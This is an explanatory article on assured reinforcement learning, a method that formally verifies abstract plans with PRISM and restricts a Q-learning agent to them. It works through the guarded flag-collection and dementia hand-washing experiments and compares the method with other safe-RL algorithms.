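# Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies (Mason, Calinescu, Kudenko and Banks)

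## The safety problem in reinforcement learning and the tools used to address it

Assured reinforcement learning (ARL) trains a software agent by trial and error while keeping its behaviour within stated safety requirements. Engineers write a small model of the task, search it for high-level plans that meet the requirements, and let the agent learn only within one of those plans. George Mason, Radu Calinescu and Daniel Kudenko of the University of York developed ARL between 2016 and 2018 with Alec Banks of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

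Mason, Calinescu, Kudenko and Banks presented the idea at a workshop in The Hague in August 2016. Two papers by Mason, Calinescu and colleagues followed in Porto in February 2017. *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (2017) set out the method with two simulated test tasks and won a best student paper award. *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) outlined the doctoral project behind the method. A book chapter came out in 2018. The fullest account is Mason's doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (2018), which Calinescu and Kudenko supervised and Dstl funded. The Ministry of Defence sponsored the research, and both Porto papers carry a note that they do not represent its views or policy.

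In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that makes the decisions) tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to favour the actions that earn the most. In their 2017 doctoral-project paper, Mason and colleagues wrote that the technique had "had little appeal" in safety-critical work because nothing guaranteed that a learned behaviour would meet safety, legal or regulatory requirements.

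### The guarded flag collection

The main example in the York papers is based on a navigation task that Dearden, Friedman and Russell used in 1998. An agent moves step by step through a building, picks up flags and leaves through a goal area. Mason and colleagues added security cameras at four doorways, and the mission ends if a camera detects the agent.

The agent starts in HallA, which opens onto RoomA, RoomD and a second corridor, HallB. RoomD holds flag D, has no camera, and leads on to the goal. Flag A lies in RoomA, behind a camera. HallB gives access to RoomB and RoomC, each guarded and each with the flag of the same letter. RoomE, which the agent can enter only from RoomC and past yet another camera, holds both E and F. Each camera sees the middle of its field of view better than the edges, so the risk depends on where in the doorway the agent crosses:

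| Doorway | Direct view | Partial view | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallA–RoomA | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| HallB–RoomB | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| HallB–RoomC | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| RoomC–RoomE | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The agent starts with none of these numbers. It has to enter and leave each guarded room, so it passes the camera twice on each trip. The probability of fetching flag A successfully is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88, if the agent keeps to the hidden edge of the doorway both ways, and 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.67, if it goes through the middle.

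Mason imagines an expensive robot on a surveillance or search-and-rescue mission. Its owners want it back, but not with almost nothing because it played too safe. They set two requirements: the agent must reach the goal with probability at least 0.75, and its expected reward must exceed 2, where each flag and reaching the goal count 1 each. The main 2017 paper words the second requirement as "more than two flags", although the formula it verifies is about expected reward. Within those limits, the owners would like both quantities to be as high as possible.

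Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. An agent that walks from HallA through RoomD to the goal meets no cameras, but it earns exactly 2, which is not enough. An agent that collects all six flags passes cameras eight times, and even if it keeps to the hidden edge every time, it reaches the goal with a probability of only about 0.62.

### How the agent learns

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the number the agent receives for that move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so a state of the flag mission must record the agent's position and which flags it holds. Six flags allow 64 combinations,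 and the detailed model has 14,976 states. The actions are single moves in the four compass directions. The rewards are 1 for each flag, 1 for the goal and −1 for capture.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. When T and R are known, standard algorithms can compute it. When they are not, the agent has to find out by acting, and the York experiments use a common algorithm for this, Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action, which estimates how much reward will follow if it takes that action there. After each move it revises the entry:

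Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for the new state s′, and it estimates the most the agent can still earn from there. The discount factor γ, which is 0.99 in the York experiments, slightly reduces that future amount. Adding r gives a new estimate of the move's value, and subtracting the old Q(s, a) gives the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the error to correct. It starts at 0.1 in these experiments and falls to zero over the run.

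Suppose every entry is still zero when the agent takes the step that picks up flag D. The error is 1, and the entry for that step rises to 0.1. If nothing else has changed the next time, the error is 0.9 and the entry rises to 0.19. The entry for the step before it also begins to rise, because the best entry in the square it leads to is no longer zero. Over repeated visits, the reward raises entries further and further back along the routes that lead to it.

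Q-learning works only if the agent tries actions whose value it does not know. Under the common ε-greedy rule, it acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Q-learning provably converges to an optimal policy if the agent visits every state infinitely often and the learning rate decays suitably, though in practice engineers stop much sooner. This exploration can be unsafe. A random step may take the agent through a camera's direct view, and the agent can learn that the middle of a doorway is worse than the edge only by getting caught many times in both places. Getting caught does no harm in a simulation, but with a real robot, unsafe behaviour during training matters as much as unsafe behaviour afterwards.

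### Why a reward does not secure a requirement

Mason lists several problems with penalties that also apply to raising the penalty for capture, which might be an engineer's first idea. Someone has to know beforehand which states, or sequences of states, are unsafe, and the right size of penalty is seldom obvious. Some requirements also need information that the states do not contain, and adding it makes the model larger and the learning slower.

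Mason and colleagues raise a more basic objection in the main 2017 paper, where they state that turning the two flag requirements into a reward function "is not possible" because an agent maximises its reward and does not hold it within a specified range. Mason is more careful in his thesis, where he writes that the approach "cannot guarantee success". He concedes that trial and error may eventually find rewards that produce a compromise between conflicting objectives, but he calls the process impractical and warns that it may not succeed at all.

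The thesis has the stronger position here, as arithmetic on the camera figures shows. For an agent that learns perfectly, always crosses at the hidden edge and does not discount the future, the best course depends on the penalty for capture. With a penalty of 1, the agent goes after all six flags and misses the first requirement. With a penalty of 10, it skips RoomA and RoomB, fetches flags C, D, E and F, and reaches the goal with probability 0.78, which meets both requirements. With a penalty of 12, it heads for the exit with flag D alone and fails the second requirement. A suitable reward therefore exists, with workable penalties from roughly 8.7 to 11.4.

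That window also depends on the exact reward rules. The main 2017 paper includes a rule, absent from the thesis's account of the rewards, that a captured agent forfeits the flags it has collected. Under that rule, the window moves to between about 4.3 and 8.7, so a penalty of 10 no longer works. Some acceptable plans do not score best at any capture penalty. For example, fetching flags B and D gives a 0.90 chance of reaching the goal and satisfies both requirements, but owners who preferred that balance of risk and reward would have to change the rewards for individual flags to get it.

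So the claim of impossibility is too strong for this example. The word "range" does not quite fit either, since both requirements are minimums. It fits the second York test task better, where the probability of calling a carer must stay between 0.05 and 0.2. In practice, though, a penalty sets how much reward is traded for safety, and the resulting level of safety is a by-product.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) have since made the same argument for deep learning in general, opposing the use of a fixed penalty in the training objective when a requirement is non-negotiable. One example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the point where sin x equals ε. No penalty of c times sin x gives this answer, because any c below 1 drives x to π/2, which breaks the limit, and any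 c above 1 drives it to 0, which obeys the limit but leaves cos x larger than necessary. In another example, a search for a penalty that would make a neural network half sparse took seven full training runs. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that in convex problems the right coefficient, if known, does recover the constrained solution, and that a penalty may be appropriate for a soft preference.

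Current work on constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety requirements separate from the reward. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the standard form, a constrained MDP, which adds a cost function alongside the reward function and restricts the search to policies that satisfy the constraint. ARL also separates the two, but it expresses the safety requirement as a logical formula and checks it against a model before learning starts.

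### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking, also called quantitative verification, is a software engineering technique that computes the chance of an event, or an expected cost, by working through every state of a model with known probabilities. A simulation would only sample some of the possible runs. The result is exact for the model, but it applies to the real task only as far as the model is accurate.

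Mason illustrates this with a program that has to send a message. It can wait, at a cost of 1, or send. Sending succeeds with probability 0.99; otherwise the program has to restart, at a cost of 10, and try again. The expected cost of getting a message through depends on how often the program waits, which the model leaves open. A model checker therefore reports a minimum of 0.10, for a program that always sends immediately, and an infinite maximum, for one that waits forever. Once a policy fixes the choice in each state, the expected cost has a single value.

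The checker used in all the York experiments is PRISM, whose main developers are at the universities of Oxford and Birmingham. It accepts requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about what happens over time and how likely it is. An engineer labels states with simple facts such as "goal" or "RoomA" and combines the labels with operators, among them F for "eventually", U for "until" and ¬ for "not". P introduces a probability and R an expected reward. Some formulas from the flag mission, with their meanings:

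- P≥0.75 [ F goal ]: with probability at least 0.75, the agent eventually reaches the goal. This is the owners' first requirement.
- R>2 [ F goal ]: the reward the agent can expect to accumulate by the end of the mission is greater than 2. This is the second requirement, and it concerns an average, so a single mission may well bring in less.
- P≥0.95 [ ¬RoomA U goal ]: with probability at least 0.95, the agent reaches the goal without having entered RoomA.
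- P=? [ F≤20 goal ]: what is the probability that the agent reaches the goal within 20 steps?

The last formula states a twenty-step limit directly. To express the same limit through rewards, an engineer would generally have to add a step counter to the state, which multiplies the size of the learning problem.

### Abstract models

PRISM cannot simply replace the learning agent. Checking every state takes a lot of computation, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features used to describe them. A more serious problem is that model checking requires the transition probabilities, and engineers usually turn to reinforcement learning because they do not have them.

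The York approach is to verify a much coarser model, an abstract MDP. It merges many detailed states into one, so all the squares of HallA become the single state "in HallA" for a given set of flags. It also merges many small moves into one, so a string of steps north and west becomes "go to RoomB". Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call such extended moves options. For the flag mission, this abstraction reduces the number of states from 14,976 to 448.

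The formal definition obtains the abstract probabilities by averaging. If s̄ and s̄′ are abstract states and o is an option, then

T̄(s̄, o, s̄′) = Σ w(s) Σ P(s′ | s, o)

where the outer sum runs over the detailed states s inside s̄ and the inner one over the detailed states s′ inside s̄′. For each starting square, the inner sum adds up the chances of ending anywhere in the target area. The weight w(s) reflects how often the agent is likely to be on that square, so squares it rarely visits count for little. Abstract rewards are weighted averages of the same kind.

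The York papers take this construction from Marthi (2007), *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, although Boutilier, Brafman and Geib (1997), in *Prioritized Goal Decomposition of Markov Decision Processes*, had already generated abstract MDPs for separate objectives and merged the resulting policies. Marthi uses the abstractions to speed up learning. His method reshapes the rewards so that the agent gets useful signals earlier, but it doesn't restrict what the agent can do. Mason and colleagues use the abstract model to decide which moves between rooms the agent may make.

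## How the method verifies a plan and restricts the learner

ARL first builds the abstract model, then searches it for a safe abstract policy, and finally restricts the learner to that policy. An abstract policy assigns one high-level move to each state of the abstract model, so it is in effect a plan of which rooms to visit and in what order.

### Building the abstract model

The engineers keep only the features of the task that affect the requirements or the objectives. For the flag mission, Mason et al. keep the rooms and halls, the passages between them, the flags collected so far and one risk figure per camera, but not the agent's exact position. This replaces 234 squares with seven locations (five rooms and two halls). Each location can occur with any of 64 combinations of flags, so the number of states falls from 14,976 to 448.

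The high-level moves are the passages out of each location. RoomA, RoomB and RoomE have a single exit each, so they require no choice. HallA and HallB have three exits each, and RoomC and RoomD have two. An abstract policy must pick an exit from each of these four locations for each combination of flags, which makes 256 choices. Half have three options and half have two, so there are 3¹²⁸ × 2¹²⁸, or about 4 × 10⁹⁹, abstract policies.

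In the PRISM model, each choice is a parameter. If the first parameter is 1, an agent in HallA with no flags goes to RoomA. It gets there and collects flag A with probability 0.94, and the camera catches it with probability 0.06. If the parameter is 2, the agent goes to RoomD instead and collects flag D at no risk. Once all 256 parameters have values, the model has only probabilities and no decisions left, which makes it a Markov chain. PRISM can then compute a single figure for the chance of reaching the goal and another for the expected reward.

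The risk figures depart from the weighted averages in the formal definition of an abstract MDP. In the main 2017 paper, Mason and colleagues use only the hidden-view probability for each camera, which puts all the weight on the hidden edge of the doorway, because the agent should be able to learn the best place to cross. The engineers therefore need to know how small the risk is at the best crossing point, but not where that point is. Similarly, their model for the second York task, an automated assistant that helps people with dementia wash their hands, uses the probabilities for the most effective style of voice prompt, which the agent has yet to discover.

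### Searching for safe plans

Nobody can check 4 × 10⁹⁹ policies one by one, so the second step is a search:

1. Generate some candidate policies.
2. Have PRISM check each candidate against every requirement, and discard any that fails.
3. Compare each survivor with the policies kept so far. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Drop any kept policy that the newcomer dominates, and keep the newcomer unless a kept policy dominates it.
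4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until several rounds in a row change nothing.

The remaining policies form an approximate Pareto front, the set of safe policies that no other known policy dominates. A person then picks one according to how much risk the mission justifies.

For example, suppose one plan collects flag D and then flag B, and another collects B and then D. Both pass the same camera twice and reach the goal with probability 0.90. The first plan's expected reward is 2.85, because the agent is certain to get D before it takes any risk. The second plan's is about 2.76, because the camera may catch the agent before it gets to D. The first plan dominates the second, so the search drops the second.

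The algorithm does not specify how to generate candidate policies. Mason et al. mention hill climbing and genetic algorithms, but they drew 10,000 policies uniformly at random. Each policy took an average of 272 milliseconds to generate and check on a laptop-class processor, and the whole run took 45.3 minutes. The search found 14 safe policies with distinct properties. The first was the 47th candidate, after 12.8 seconds, and the last was the 1,762nd, after about eight minutes. Later candidates included other safe policies, but their properties matched those of one of the 14.

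The number is as low as fourteen, despite the enormous space, partly because most of the 256 choices make no difference. Some concern situations that can't arise, such as holding flag F without flag E, since the agent always collects the two together. Others concern situations that the policy's own earlier choices rule out. Many random policies also never finish the mission. For example, if a policy sends an agent without flags from HallA to HallB and from HallB back to HallA, the agent walks between the two halls forever.

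Finding the most rewarding safe plan, which Mason calls C, also depended partly on luck. The plan requires nine particular choices, five with three options and four with two, so a random policy makes all nine once in 3,888 draws on average. A search of 10,000 random candidates would therefore miss plan C about one time in thirteen. Mason acknowledges that the search may overlook better policies, or find no safe policy when safe ones are rare, and recommends a genetic algorithm for large spaces.

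### Three plans worked by hand

Mason selected three policies, A, B and C, from the front for the learning experiments. A reader can reproduce the policies' published figures by hand from the PRISM code in the thesis's appendix. Under each policy, the agent fetches flag D first and crosses every guarded doorway at the hidden edge. The model counts a flag even if a camera catches the agent later, so the expected reward is the sum of the probabilities of getting each flag and of reaching the goal.

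- **Plan A** adds one room behind a 5% camera, either RoomB or RoomC. Two crossings give a probability of reaching the goal of 0.95² = 0.90. The expected reward is 1 for flag D, 0.95 for the flag in the room and 0.9025 for the goal, a total of 2.85.
- **Plan B** adds both RoomB and RoomC. Four crossings give 0.95⁴ = 0.81. The agent has made one crossing when it gets the first of the two flags and three when it gets the second, so the expected reward is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ = 3.62.
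- **Plan C** goes through RoomC into RoomE and back. The probability of reaching the goal is 0.95² × 0.93² = 0.78. RoomE holds two flags, so the expected reward is 1 + 0.95 + 2 × (0.95 × 0.93) + 0.78 = 4.50.

The appendix also assigns two risks, p5 and p6, to passages without cameras but never defines them. Setting both to zero reproduces the published figures and agrees with the extract in the main text of the thesis, where the agent walks from HallA to RoomD at no risk.

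By the same arithmetic, these three plans make up the entire Pareto front. A plan that enters three guarded rooms has at most a 0.72 chance of reaching the goal (with RoomA, RoomB and RoomC), so a safe plan can enter no more than two. Every safe plan with different figures is worse than plan A, B or C on at least one objective and no better on the other.

PRISM doesn't accept negative rewards alongside positive ones in a single reward structure, and the abstract model leaves out the penalty of 1 that the agent receives for capture in training. Subtracting this penalty lowers the three expected rewards to about 2.8, 3.4 and 4.3, all still above 2.

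The plan with the highest reward in the abstract model collects all six flags, but its 0.62 chance of reaching the goal is too low. It fetches flag D, then visits RoomC, RoomE, RoomB and finally RoomA, for an expected reward of about 5.74. This calculation is not in Mason's thesis. The search has to reject such policies before it compares rewards.

### Restricting the learner

In the third step, the chosen abstract policy becomes a filter on the agent's actions. Write z(s) for the abstract state that contains the detailed state s, and π̄ for the chosen policy. Mason's rule removes action a from state s if the action can lead to some state s′ for which

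z(s) ≠ z(s′) and T̄(z(s), π̄(z(s)), z(s′)) = 0

The method blocks a step if it would take the agent into a different abstract state and the move chosen by the plan never leads to that state. Steps that stay within the same abstract state are always allowed.

Suppose the plan never enters RoomA and the agent is on the square just north of its starting point. Another step north would take it through the doorway into RoomA, so the program deletes "north" from the list of actions for that square. The agent can still go in the other directions. The allowed actions also depend on the flags the agent has collected, because these are part of the abstract state. Under plan C, an agent in RoomD with only flag D cannot leave through the goal and has to go back to HallA. When it returns with flags C, D, E and F, it can leave through the goal but cannot go back to HallA.

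To apply the rule, the engineers need to know which room each square belongs to and which steps cross between rooms. They do not need a list of dangerous squares, and Mason et al. consider this an advantage over methods that require every unsafe state to be listed in advance.

The formula does not quite fit the flag model, though. In the abstract model, an agent has flag B as soon as it enters RoomB. In the detailed task, it enters without the flag and has to walk to it. The plan's move never leads to the abstract state of being in RoomB without flag B, so the rule, taken literally, would stop the agent at the door. Mason's explanation avoids this problem, since he writes that the agent's exploration "is restricted only by which rooms it can enter". The filter presumably compares locations when the agent goes through a doorway and lets it pick up flags freely.

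If the filter works on locations, an agent exploring under plan A may enter and leave RoomB repeatedly without taking the flag. This affects safety during training because the agent passes the camera each time, while PRISM's figure of 0.90 accounts for only two crossings.

Within the permitted rooms, the agent still must learn where the flags are, how to walk from one doorway to the next and where to cross in front of each camera. It does this with ordinary Q-learning and ε-greedy exploration.

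### What the guarantee depends on

PRISM's figures apply to an agent that already crosses every doorway at the hidden edge, which an agent in training doesn't yet do. The table shows how the probability of reaching the goal changes with where the agent crosses the doorways, assuming that it otherwise follows the plan exactly. The required probability is 0.75.

| Plan | All crossings hidden | One crossing in partial view | All in partial view | All in direct view |
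|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.74 or 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Only the figures in the first column come from the verified model; the others follow from the camera probabilities. Plan A misses the requirement only if the agent makes both crossings in direct view. Plan C misses it even if the agent learns three of its four crossings perfectly and makes the fourth in partial view. All three plans fail if every crossing is in direct view.

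In the introduction to the main 2017 paper, Mason and colleagues write that the abstract policies leave a restricted problem that the agent "can explore without violating any of the constraints". Later, they say the guarantee holds only if the agent learns enough to find an optimal policy, and warn that "suboptimal RL policies may not satisfy the safety requirements". An agent that is still exploring is suboptimal almost by definition. In the ARL runs on this task, ε starts at 0.6, so more than half of the agent's early steps are random. The two statements are compatible only if "constraints" in the first means the list of forbidden rooms. The agent obeys that list from its first step, but its chance of reaching the goal may be well below 0.75 until it has learned the doorways.

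Mason follows an established division of the field between techniques that make the final policy safe and techniques that make exploration safe. He puts ARL in the first group because the agent explores as usual within its limits. The restriction makes training less dangerous, since an agent under plan A never meets the camera at RoomE, but it does not give training a verified level of safety.

The guarantee also depends on the reward. ARL is motivated by the claim that rewards are an unreliable way to secure safety, but within the permitted rooms only the reward gives the agent a reason to prefer the hidden edge. The flag mission's reward provides that reason, because an agent that gets caught loses a point and the chance to collect anything more. If a task's reward took no account of the hazard, a perfectly trained agent could follow the verified plan and still take the riskiest line through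 every doorway. PRISM would not detect this, because the abstract model contains only the risk at the best crossing point.

More recent theory helps clarify what has been verified. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) calls an abstraction realizable, roughly, if, wherever the agent enters a region, some behaviour in the detailed task comes close to the outcomes and values that the abstraction assigns to each high-level move. Any policy for such an abstraction has a counterpart in the detailed task that does nearly as well. The flag model seems to meet this standard, since an agent can get to the hidden edge of a doorway from anywhere in the room. So at least one detailed behaviour under plan C reaches the goal with probability 0.78, but other behaviours the plan allows do worse, and training has to find a good one.

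The abstract model could be built from the worst figures, the direct-view probabilities, instead of the best. A verified plan would then meet its requirements wherever in the doorway the agent crossed, provided that the agent kept to the planned number of crossings. But no plan for the flag mission would pass verification. A single visit to RoomB or RoomC would reduce the chance of reaching the goal to 0.85² = 0.72, and a visit to RoomA would reduce it to 0.67. The only plan that reaches the goal often enough avoids the cameras altogether, but its reward is exactly 2 and the requirement is more than 2. With the partial-view figures, plans that enter one guarded room would pass, but plans B and C would not.

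This result holds for deterministic policies, which always make the same choice in the same state and are the only kind Mason considers. A randomised plan could meet both requirements even with the direct-view figures. If the agent collected flag D and then tossed a fair coin to decide whether to leave or go back for flag B, it would reach the goal with probability 0.86, and its expected reward would be about 2.29. But half of the missions would carry a 28% risk of capture, which the owners might not regard as meeting the spirit of their requirement.

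Because PRISM checks only the plan, the York team has to test the learned policy separately. In their doctoral-project paper, Mason and colleagues propose running the policy many times and comparing the results with the verified figures. The experiments use 10,000 runs for each final policy, which is enough to estimate a probability near 0.78 with a standard error of about 0.004. The methods covered by *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) instead verify the trained policy before deployment. Some use a solver that either proves that the policy has a required property or returns a counterexample. Repeated testing is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot would be captured about 2,200 times in 10,000 missions under plan C.

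## Results in two simulated tasks, and what happens when the model is wrong

Mason tested ARL on the flag mission and on a simulated hand-washing assistant. For each task he trained a baseline by ordinary Q-learning and then trained agents under three verified plans. He did five training runs for each of these four conditions and ran every final policy 10,000 times. The thesis repeats these results from the main 2017 paper and explains them more fully.

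### The flag mission

| Training | Episodes | Probability of reaching the goal | Published reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 20 million | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| ARL, plan A | 100,000 | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| ARL, plan B | 100,000 | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| ARL, plan C | 100,000 | 0.78 | 4.50 |

The policies learned under plans A, B and C met both requirements and matched PRISM's figures. The baseline fell short of the required 0.75, even though it trained for 200 times as many episodes (attempts at the mission). Runs of more than a billion episodes did no better.

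Mason attributes the slow learning to the doorways. Neighbouring parts of a doorway differ in risk by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and the agent learns the difference only by getting caught. It needs about 220 crossings at each spot to separate a 5% risk from a 10% risk by two standard errors. The agent must also learn each doorway afresh for every combination of flags it might carry, because each combination has its own entries in the table. A verified plan closes some doorways and fixes the order of the rest, which leaves far fewer entries to learn.

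Some of the speed-up comes from the engineers giving ARL a map of the building and the lowest risk at each camera, while the baseline agent started with nothing. A comparison with an unrestricted agent that had the same information, perhaps in the form of Marthi's reshaped rewards, would have been more informative, but the York team did not run one.

The published rewards also seem to use two scales. Including the capture penalty used in training would lower plan C's average reward from PRISM's 4.50 to 4.28. The published figure is 4.50, which suggests that the ARL rows leave the penalty out.

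The baseline's reward of 4.01 probably includes the penalty for being caught, while the ARL rewards do not. The thesis repeats the 4.01 among the results of another algorithm, whose agents earned 3.4 when they reached the goal 80% of the time and 2.7 when they reached it 88% of the time. Plans B and A have similar probabilities of reaching the goal, and subtracting the penalty from their rewards gives 3.43 and 2.75. The baseline's agents were caught in 28% of missions, so without the penalty they would have earned about 4.01 + 0.28 = 4.29, against 4.50 for plan C. Plan C's advantage would then be 0.21 rather than 0.49. This is an inference from the numbers, since Mason does not describe two reward scales. The main 2017 paper's rule that a captured agent forfeits its flags can't explain the ARL rewards, because under that rule plan C would earn at most 3.9.

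The baseline's results match those of an agent that fetched flags D, B, C and A, kept to the hidden edge throughout and never entered RoomE. Such an agent would reach the goal with probability 0.72 and earn 4.29, so the baseline may have learned to handle its doorways well and missed only the two flags in RoomE. The match may also be a coincidence, because the baseline's standard error of 0.0073 is more than three times what sampling alone would produce, which suggests that the five runs probably ended with different policies.

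Mason concedes that the baseline might meet the requirements after a vast number of further episodes. This is unlikely, because the rewards would lead a perfect learner to try to collect all six flags, leaving it only a 0.62 chance of reaching the goal. Such an agent earns about 5.36 after the penalty, so the baseline still had a lot to learn, but most of that learning would have made it less safe.

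### The hand-washing assistant

The other task adapts a system for guiding people with dementia through washing their hands, described by Boger, Hoey, Poupart and colleagues in 2006. The user has to turn on the tap, apply soap, wet the hands, rinse and dry. At any stage the user may repeat a step, do the wrong one or slip back to an earlier stage. The assistant can stay silent, give a spoken prompt or call a caregiver. Prompts differ in the voice's gender, volume and sternness, and the agent must learn which style works best.

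Mason and colleagues used a simulated user instead of patients, and set the probabilities of progress and error themselves, based on the complexity of each step. For example, at the start of the task, the simulated user makes a mistake with probability 0.36 if the assistant is silent and 0.09 if it uses the best prompt.

The team wanted a caregiver to help at least once every four days but no more than once a day. With five hand-washings a day, the probability of calling the caregiver during each one must be between 0.05 and 0.2. Within that range, the objectives were to call the caregiver as rarely as possible and to keep the user's distress low, with distress defined as the expected number of prompts.

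An abstract policy for this task is a set of 13 thresholds. Twelve of them, one for each unfinished stage, set how many mistakes the user must have made before the assistant starts to prompt at that stage. The thirteenth sets the number of mistakes at which it calls the caregiver. In one example under plan C, the user makes five mistakes before getting a single prompt, then gets stuck with soapy, wet hands. The plan allows no prompt at that stage, and the assistant calls the caregiver after the ninth mistake.

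Safe plans were much easier to find than in the flag mission. Of 10,000 random candidates, 786 met both limits and had distinct properties, and the search took under two minutes. The first safe plan was the fourth candidate and the last new one was the 9,977th, so a longer search might have found better plans. Mason again picked three from the Pareto front and labelled them A, B and C.

| Training | Probability of calling the caregiver, verified | Learned | Distress, verified | Learned |
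|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | – | 0.0004 | – | 8.31 |
| ARL, plan A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| ARL, plan B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| ARL, plan C | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

The baseline agent almost never called the caregiver because the rewards favoured prompting. Finishing the task earns 500, each prompt subtracts 1 and a call subtracts 300. An agent that calls at once therefore earns 200, while one that finishes using only prompts earns about 492. The rewards don't reflect the lower limit of 0.05, so ordinary learning was bound to fail to meet it, however well it maximised reward.

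Under ARL, the thresholds determine nearly all of the agent's behaviour, leaving it to choose the voice. The filter removes prompts while the number of mistakes is below the threshold for the current stage. Once the user reaches the overall limit, the filter removes every action except calling the caregiver. The choice of voice still affects safety, because a less effective voice leads to more mistakes and therefore more calls. Mason attributes the small excess under plan C, 0.18 against 0.17, to learning that had not quite finished, though rounding could account for most of it.

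ARL used 100 million training episodes here, against one million for ordinary learning. Mason and colleagues explain that the plans forbid prompts in many states, so the agent has fewer chances to compare voices. That can't fully explain a hundredfold increase, since the average number of prompts fell only four- to sixfold. Mason later plotted training on the same task over just one million episodes, so either 100 million was more than the task needed or the later agents stopped early. ARL does not always speed up learning as it did in the flag mission, because a restriction that reduces what the agent has to learn can also slow learning by leaving fewer chances to learn the rest.

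### Two rival algorithms

The thesis discusses eight other approaches to safe reinforcement learning, but Mason ran only two, judging the others unsuitable for his tasks. Some need the full transition probabilities or a physics simulator. One requires that the agent always be able to return to earlier states, which rules out finishing a mission. Another needs a way to recognise risky states, but in these tasks the risk builds up over a sequence of moves.

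He also excluded methods that start from a known safe behaviour, arguing that neither task has one. This is debatable, because walking through RoomD to the goal carries no risk, and elsewhere in the thesis he suggests calling the caregiver as a safe fallback. Neither behaviour meets the full requirements, but a learner could have started from them.

The first algorithm he ran is Heger's worst-case learning, from 1994. It changes the Q-learning update to

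Q(s, a) ← min [ Q(s, a), r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Entries can only fall, so the table has to start with high values. If a camera catches the agent once on a particular step, the entry for that step drops permanently to −1, even if the risk of being caught was only 5%.

In all five runs of the flag mission, the agent reached the goal directly, without picking up any flags, and earned a reward of 1 each time. In all five runs of the hand-washing task, it called the caregiver immediately. This makes sense because a user could in principle keep making mistakes forever.

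The flag result is harder to understand. The agent ignores even flag D, which carries no risk, and Mason argues that this is because the worst case is capture with no flags. But before discounting, collecting flag D and then leaving guarantees a reward of 2, while leaving without it guarantees 1, so a correct worst-case learner should take the flag. The runs may have stopped too early, or the implementation may have had a fault. Even with flag D, the algorithm would have failed, since the requirement is a reward above 2.

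The other algorithm is risk-sensitive learning, published by Mihatsch and Neuneier in 2002. It modifies Q-learning by multiplying positive errors in each update by 1 − k and negative ones by 1 + k, where k is a setting between −1 and 1. At k = 0.5, a result worse than expected counts three times as much as one better than expected by the same amount. At k = 0, the method is ordinary Q-learning.

| k | Probability of reaching the goal | Published reward |
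|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.47 | 4.37 |
| −0.45 | 0.58 | 4.10 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 3.93 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.88 to 0.89 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

Every setting tested from 0.2 to 0.7 met both flag requirements. The published rewards are lower than ARL's, but the capture penalty would explain most of the gap if they include it. Removing it would raise 3.4 to about 3.6 and 2.7 to about 2.8, close to the 3.62 and 2.85 of plans B and A. So an algorithm with one adjustable number and no model of the building found policies about as good as two of ARL's three, though nothing like plan C. Mason objects that each setting took as much training as the baseline and that engineers can find a setting that works only by trial and error. These are fair objections about the training required, and an engineer would also have no verified figures to aim for.

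Risk-sensitive learning did much worse at hand-washing. The probability of calling the caregiver stayed below 0.03 up to k = 0.79 and reached 1 at k = 0.9. It was within the required range only for k between about 0.844 and 0.879, where distress was still above 7. Mason thinks even these results are an artefact, because a fully trained agent should switch abruptly from always prompting to always calling, and the intermediate probabilities come from agents that had not finished learning.

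The experiments didn't compare ARL with any method from constrained optimisation, although such methods are its most natural competitors. These methods limit the expected value of a separate cost. In the flag mission, that cost could be 1 for each capture, with a limit of 0.25 on its expected value, and two similar limits would cover the caregiver range. The main 2017 paper discusses one such method, published by Geibel in 2006, and Mason and colleagues say that ARL can express the same constraints and more. The experiments don't show which approach would satisfy these constraints more efficiently.

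### Revising a wrong model

In all these experiments, the abstract model was correct. If a camera is better than the engineers believe, PRISM may approve a plan that is unsafe in the real task. In their doctoral-project paper, Mason and colleagues described a remedy as work in progress, and the thesis develops it as ARL with knowledge revision (ARL-KR):

1. Search the current abstract model for safe plans, choose one and train the agent under it.
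2. Run the learned policy many times and compare the results with the requirements. If it meets them, stop.
3. Otherwise, save the plan and its table of Q-values. Replace the model's probabilities and rewards with averages observed in the task, or with better figures from elsewhere.
4. Search the revised model for a new safe plan.
5. Fill a new table with any old Q-values that still apply, train again and return to step 2.

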